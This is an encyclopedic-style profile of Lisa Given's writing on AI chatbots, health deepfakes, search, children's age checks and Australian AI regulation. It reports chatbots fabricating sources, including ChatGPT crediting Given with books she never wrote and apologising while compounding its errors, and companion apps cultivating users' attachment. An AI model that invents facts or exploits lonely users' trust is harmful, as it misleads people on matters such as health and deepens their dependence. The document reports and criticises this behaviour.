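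The developers' intentions are therefore the ones that matter. Given and her co-authors argue that developers' beliefs and intentions can create social harms and bring developers into conflict with users. This is a weaker claim than that developers set out to take advantage of anyone. Developers may not have planned some of the behaviour. Merete Monrad, a Danish researcher who studies anger, traces the feeling rules in chatbots' answers to their training text, which reflects the conventions of English speakers online. A model trained on millions of human apologies will produce apologies. Companies can still adjust a model's tone and choose how to sell it, and they are responsible for those choices.

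The three developers also had different interests. The charity behind Tessa wanted to help people with eating disorders and gained nothing from misleading them, so its failure looks more like carelessness than exploitation. Luka has a commercial reason to keep people attached to Replika, so the strong sense is easier to defend there. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Because their argument is theoretical, they explain why the practice would be wrong but don't establish what any particular company intended.

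Studies of customer-service chatbots have linked trust mainly to correct answers, efficiency and apparent expertise, which fits the finding that charm can't make up for errors indefinitely. Studies of companion chatbots, by contrast, have found that a human-like manner encourages people to confide in a chatbot and grow attached to it, and accuracy matters less when someone mainly wants company. Some users report feeling understood by a chatbot while knowing that it understands nothing. They may still come to depend on it, but it is hard to say that they have been deceived.

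The line between assistants and companions is also becoming less clear. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people's relationships with Replika and ChatGPT, raises questions about general-purpose systems that combine both roles. Someone who confides in ChatGPT may carry that trust over when they ask it about medicines. The worry about empathy and misinformation seems strongest in this situation.

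Researchers could test that worry by giving two groups the same mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers, with warm apologies for one group and plain corrections for the other, and measuring how long each kept relying on the chatbot. If the group that received apologies relied on wrong answers for longer, the apologies would be doing users measurable harm. To show that a company wanted this effect, researchers would need internal evidence, such as design documents or the company's own tests of how tone affects use.

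## Her public arguments about AI, search and regulation

Given makes most of her public arguments in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Her list *Podcasts, Conversation Articles & Other Publications* includes 33 articles published there from 2018 to 2025, some with co-authors. Of the 24 from 2024 and 2025, 15 are about children online or age checks. The nine earlier articles range more widely, from *Game of Thrones* fans to the librarians at Australia's national broadcaster. In several of the later articles, she asks the government to hold technology companies responsible for harm to their users.

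### Misinformation and the reader's own checks

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Given described two tests she had run in *AI tools are generating convincing misinformation* (The Conversation). She asked the image generator Dall-E 2 for a white cat like hers. The cat in the first picture had matted fur and cloudy eyes, which showed it was fake, but the second picture could have misled almost anyone. She then asked ChatGPT what Lisa Given was best known for. It credited her with two books she hadn't written and a journal she had never edited. When she objected, it apologised, made more errors and left out *Looking for Information*.

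Two tests can't show how common such errors were, but they show why readers miss them, since a stranger would have had no reason to doubt a plausible book title. Given therefore told readers to look up any source a chatbot names and, if it exists, check whether the chatbot has represented it fairly. For a suspicious picture, she suggested looking for details that don't fit or running a reverse image search to find where else it has appeared. She also wanted organisations to plan for errors before they adopted the tools.

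Two years later she turned to health deepfakes, pictures, videos or recordings that make a real person appear to do or say something they never did. Given's *Here's what to look out for so you don't get scammed* described fake videos from December 2024 in which experts from a Melbourne diabetes institute promoted a supplement. The doctor shown had to warn his patients. Earlier that year, scammers had used the face of the science broadcaster Karl Kruszelnicki to sell pills on Facebook. Some users reported the advertisements and learned that the ads did not break the platform's rules.

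Suppose a man with high blood pressure sees a video of a famous cardiologist recommending a herbal pill. Given passes on the eSafety Commissioner's advice to look for blurring, odd blinking or badly synchronised sound, and to ask whether the cardiologist would be likely to say this. She adds advice from the *British Medical Journal*, such as contacting the supposed endorser and reporting the video. Most importantly, the man should ask his doctor or pharmacist before taking the pill.

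Visual checks will become less reliable, as Given's second cat example already suggested, but questions about context should stay useful for longer. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found accounts using deepfakes of real doctors and academics to sell health products. One showed a Professor Taylor-Robinson explaining the menopause. Even if the video seemed real, anyone who looked him up could have discovered that the menopause is not his subject.

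Given is less convincing on the scale of health misinformation. She calls its worldwide growth "exponential" but gives no measurement of it. She reports that manipulated videos of doctors on TikTok Shop had more than 10 million views, but view counts don't measure how many people believed the claims or bought the products.

### Search engines

Checking a source is only practical if people can find it and afford to read it. In their 2023 article for Google's 25th birthday, Sanderson and colleagues traced the history of search partly by looking at who paid for it. In the 1950s, librarians answered questions by telephone and letter for free, but sometimes took days or weeks. By the 1990s, a service called FT PROFILE could search British newspapers quickly, but it charged £1.60 a minute. Google made searching fast and free, although many of the articles and books it finds still cost money.

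The four authors predicted that people would commonly read an AI summary at the top of the results instead of looking through the pages. They worried that readers would trust these summaries blindly, and that errors would spread as other tools paraphrased them without naming a source. They also expected more material to move behind paywalls, so that AI might transform search without improving access. Sanderson and colleagues disclosed that Google Australia had contributed funding to ADM+S, which Thomas directs. The funding is relevant because the history is largely admiring of the company.

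Search and AI did merge. In RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?*, from May 2026, Sanderson explains that an AI tool often turns a question into several web searches and builds its answer from the documents it finds. These answers can be easier to check than those ChatGPT gave in 2023, if the tool shows its sources and the reader opens them.

Given's articles on search in 2025 were about a new Australian safety code, which the technology industry drafted and the eSafety Commissioner announced that July. The code limits what search engines may show to under-18s, and a single breach can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. Telangana Today's *Search engines will soon start filtering adult content under new eSafety rules* (2025), a reprint of her December article, gives the timetable. From 27 December 2025, search engines had to blur pornographic and violent images for people who weren't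 logged in, though anyone could still click through. They also had to push down results that promote suicide or self-harm, and display helplines. By 27 June 2026, they had to check whether account holders were over 18 and filter results for those who weren't.

She pointed out that families share devices and stay logged in, so a child may search on a parent's account, and that a filter that blocks the word "breast" could hide advice on checking for cancer. In July, in SBS's *Old enough to Google?*, she added that the code covered Gemini's answers inside Google Search but might not cover the separate ChatGPT app. The SBS version carries a correction because the article first said that the code did not define a child's age and implied that eSafety helped to draft it.

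RNZ (2025) quoted her as saying she had seen nothing like the age checks anywhere else in the world. In AAP's *Googling without ID is not banned under new regulations*, she explained that people of any age could still search without logging in.

Supporters of the code say it is meant to stop children from coming across pornography by accident. In a 2022 eSafety survey of more than 1,000 Australians aged 16 to 18, one in three had first seen pornography before they were 13, often without looking for it. Dr Duxbury defended the code in The Nightly's *Google, Microsoft allow kids to browse logged out*, accepting that children could log out but saying they would no longer see such images immediately. This is a good answer to Given's point about workarounds, since a child who logs out to look for pornography isn't finding it by accident. It doesn't address her point about filters that hide useful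 information, or the privacy risks of identity documents, facial recognition and guessing age from personal data, which were a large part of the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission, *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025).

### Children, chatbots and the social media ban

In May 2025 Google announced that it would open Gemini to children under 13 through Family Link accounts, which parents use to control a child's apps. Given (2025) called this a risky move in *Google is rolling out its Gemini AI chatbot to kids under 13*. She doubted that young children would understand that a search engine finds pages somebody wrote, while a chatbot composes new text. Drawing on her study of feeling rules, she also warned that children could trust a polite chatbot that gives false information, or mistake it for a real person.

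Google argued that children could use Gemini under a parent's supervision to get homework help and make up stories. Engadget's *Kids under 13 will soon get supervised access to Google Gemini* reported that the company promised guardrails against unsafe content and told parents that Gemini can make mistakes. Google also said it would not train its AI on children's data. Given replied that parents could not rely on guardrails alone, and that a crude filter might block a child's questions about puberty.

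Later testing supported her concern about content. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers "High Risk". The group's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) described both as adult products with extra safety features. However, the group's *Gemini Under 13* recommends moderate use under direct supervision, not a ban. It also says parents can turn access on, whereas Given had reported that access would be on unless parents turned it off, so Google may have changed the default.

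Given has also written about fears of AI as a cultural subject. In September 2023 she, Sarah Polkinghorne and the screen scholar Jessica Balanzategui published an article headed "Is AI coming for our kids?" According to its subtitle, the latest wave of "pop-cultural tech anxiety" should surprise nobody. Her objections to Gemini, by contrast, concern the features of one product.

She wrote far more about Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which Parliament passed in November 2024 and which took effect in December 2025. In September 2024, in RMIT University's *Social media ban not an effective solution*, she called the plan premature and said it was not backed by clear evidence. She thought children needed to learn to use these platforms, with help from parents and teachers.

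Her other main doubt was about enforcement. The government's trial of age-checking technology reported in 2025 that checks "can be done". Given responded in two articles, whose titles mention errors, privacy risks and conflicting evidence. Her list *Media Coverage & Commentary* includes a June 2025 ABC News report that the technology had mistaken children for 37-year-olds.

Both sides can be right about the trial, because a method can work for most people and still fail for those near the age limit, where the law most depends on accuracy. An estimate that is two years out makes no difference to a 40-year-old but may determine whether a 15-year-old gets an account.

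In SBS's *Social media giants to get in line over online harms*, Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, admitted that some children would get around the ban. She thought its main value was in giving parents a norm to point to in arguments at home. In 2024 research, about nine in ten adults supported age checks, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*.

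Evidence that teenagers use fake birthdays does little to undermine Rowland's argument, since a norm can influence families even when some children break it. Given's objection that a ban leaves the harmful material online is stronger. When the government added YouTube to the ban, she said in RMIT University's *Harmful content outweighs educational content* that harmful content was the root of the problem.

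The ban also has drawbacks. Spichak (2026) cites a report in which 51% of Australian teenagers said they were getting less news as a direct result of it. Given noted in Net FM's *Australia picks a new fight with tech monster* that children were already talking to ChatGPT and companion apps, which the ban does not cover. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that other governments have nevertheless copied the age limit.

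The gap she had identified around chatbots has since narrowed. In September 2025 the regulator called chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexual conversations a "clear and present danger" to children and announced new rules for them, The Star reported in *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025). Given's December article listed age checks for AI services that can produce such content among the codes due in the following months.

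### Rules for high-risk AI and the Office of AI

In January 2024 the Australian government said it would regulate only the uses of AI with the greatest potential for harm, and would appoint a temporary group of experts to advise it. Given called the approach proportional in a comment for RMIT University, but questioned the details in *Australia plans to regulate high-risk AI* (The Conversation). She mainly argued that risk depends on context. A knitting needle is harmless at home, but airport security treats it as dangerous. A fixed list of high-risk tools or settings would therefore miss some harms.

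She suggested borrowing from research ethics. Before a study involving people begins, Australian researchers must identify who might be harmed, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and look for ways to reduce it. A committee then considers whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. An employer buying software to rank job applicants could follow the same steps, checking, for instance, whether it marks women down. The comparison has limits, because a study follows an approved plan while a software company may change its product every month.

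That is one reason for her second proposal, a permanent advisory body that could respond to new tools and new uses of old ones. She wanted its members to include small businesses and social scientists as well as computing experts. She also asked for some rules outside high-risk settings, such as a requirement to label AI-generated images.

The government then proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Bright Law's *AI Regulation in Australia* lists the proposed tests, which included risks to a person's rights, health and legal position. The government later abandoned the plan, and Women's Agenda's *Ban social media but drop ‘mandatory guardrails’ on AI?* criticised the decision for leaving children exposed to companion chatbots. The main argument against special rules is that existing laws on safety, discrimination and consumer protection already cover much of the harm, so a new system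 could add costs for little benefit. Given's article partly supports this view, since she says Australia can adapt many existing rules to AI, but she doesn't think they are enough.

In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and plans for a national AI framework. Given welcomed both in RMIT University's *Why Australia’s new office marks a turning point for AI governance* (2026). She said that concerns as varied as data centres' use of water and energy, job losses, copyright and privacy needed coordination. The office is closer to the lasting body she had asked for than a temporary group would have been. Coordination may not change what companies do without binding rules. Her statement partly addresses this doubt, because she also welcomed the return of a law she had supported since 2024.

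### The digital duty of care

That law is the digital duty of care, which obliges technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. When the government first proposed it in November 2024, Given welcomed it in *Australia will impose a ‘digital duty of care’ on tech companies*, on the condition in her subtitle that "it can be enforced". In a passage reprinted by Startup Daily, she argued that it could reduce harm without cutting young people off from useful material and online communities, and that companies would be more likely to comply if several countries made similar demands. She acknowledged that the European and British laws were too new for anyone to know their full effect.

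The government then let the proposal lapse for more than a year, and Given repeatedly called for its return. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Smalley reports that companies must assess their risks in writing every year, protect under-18s from material such as pornography and the promotion of eating disorders, and let users opt out of feeds chosen by algorithm. The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media and games, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's May outline, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), states that the regulator will focus on failures in a company's systems and will not usually rule on individual posts.

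Late amendments by the Greens, a minor party, partly met Given's condition. They raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue and gave people a right to sue social media companies in Australian courts, as ABC News' *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026) reported. Nobody can judge enforcement yet. Under the September draft, the duty would start 12 months after royal assent, the final formal step in making a law. If the act keeps that timing, the duty will begin in late 2027 or soon after and replace the search code and related codes.

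The main argument against the act is that it will lead companies to censor lawful speech. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that vaguely defined harms combined with huge fines would push platforms to do so. Australia's conservative opposition agreed, and in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) Senator Sarah Henderson attacked the act's "undefined concepts of harm". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the law would let Australians choose what they see, instead of leaving the decision to someone in the United States. His reply is a fair defence of letting users control their feeds, but it doesn't address the incentive for platforms to delete anything doubtful.

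The law firm Mallesons pointed out in *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) that the draft of the measure Given preferred to a ban required different protection for adults, under-18s and under-16s. Companies can provide that only if they know users' ages, so the measure also requires the age checks she had criticised.

The harms Mallesons listed from the draft also do not include false health claims. Given called for the law in 2025 because of fake doctors selling supplements, but the law may not cover them unless the minister uses a power to add new kinds of harmful material.

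### The 2025 workshop and catastrophic risk

Given's request for social scientists on advisory bodies also motivated the workshop she convened at RMIT in 2025 with Joann Cattlin, Alexandra Ridgway and Falk Scholer. The convenors thought AI research too often left out the people who use the tools. The four themes were socially responsible AI, access to information, the workplace, and care for people with complex needs. Given led the group on socially responsible AI. Participants wrote ideas on posters, and the groups rotated to comment on one another's work.

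They agreed on several concerns, including bias, the ethics of training data and people's freedom to refuse AI. They also found that "responsible AI" meant different things in different disciplines. They proposed modest steps for the short term, such as surveys of how people experience AI tools, and left regulatory reform for later. The report says such research needs partners in government, industry and the community, yet all 22 people on its participant list worked at universities, 15 of them at RMIT.

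The linguist Emily Bender gave the closing lecture, to an audience of 250, on how AI systems work and the "hype and doom" in public debate about them. The invitation doesn't mean that Given shares Bender's views. Given appears to have taken no public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. None of the titles in her lists of articles and media comments, which run to December 2025, mentions the subject. She writes about harms that users already face, such as false information, scams, unsuitable content and loss of privacy.
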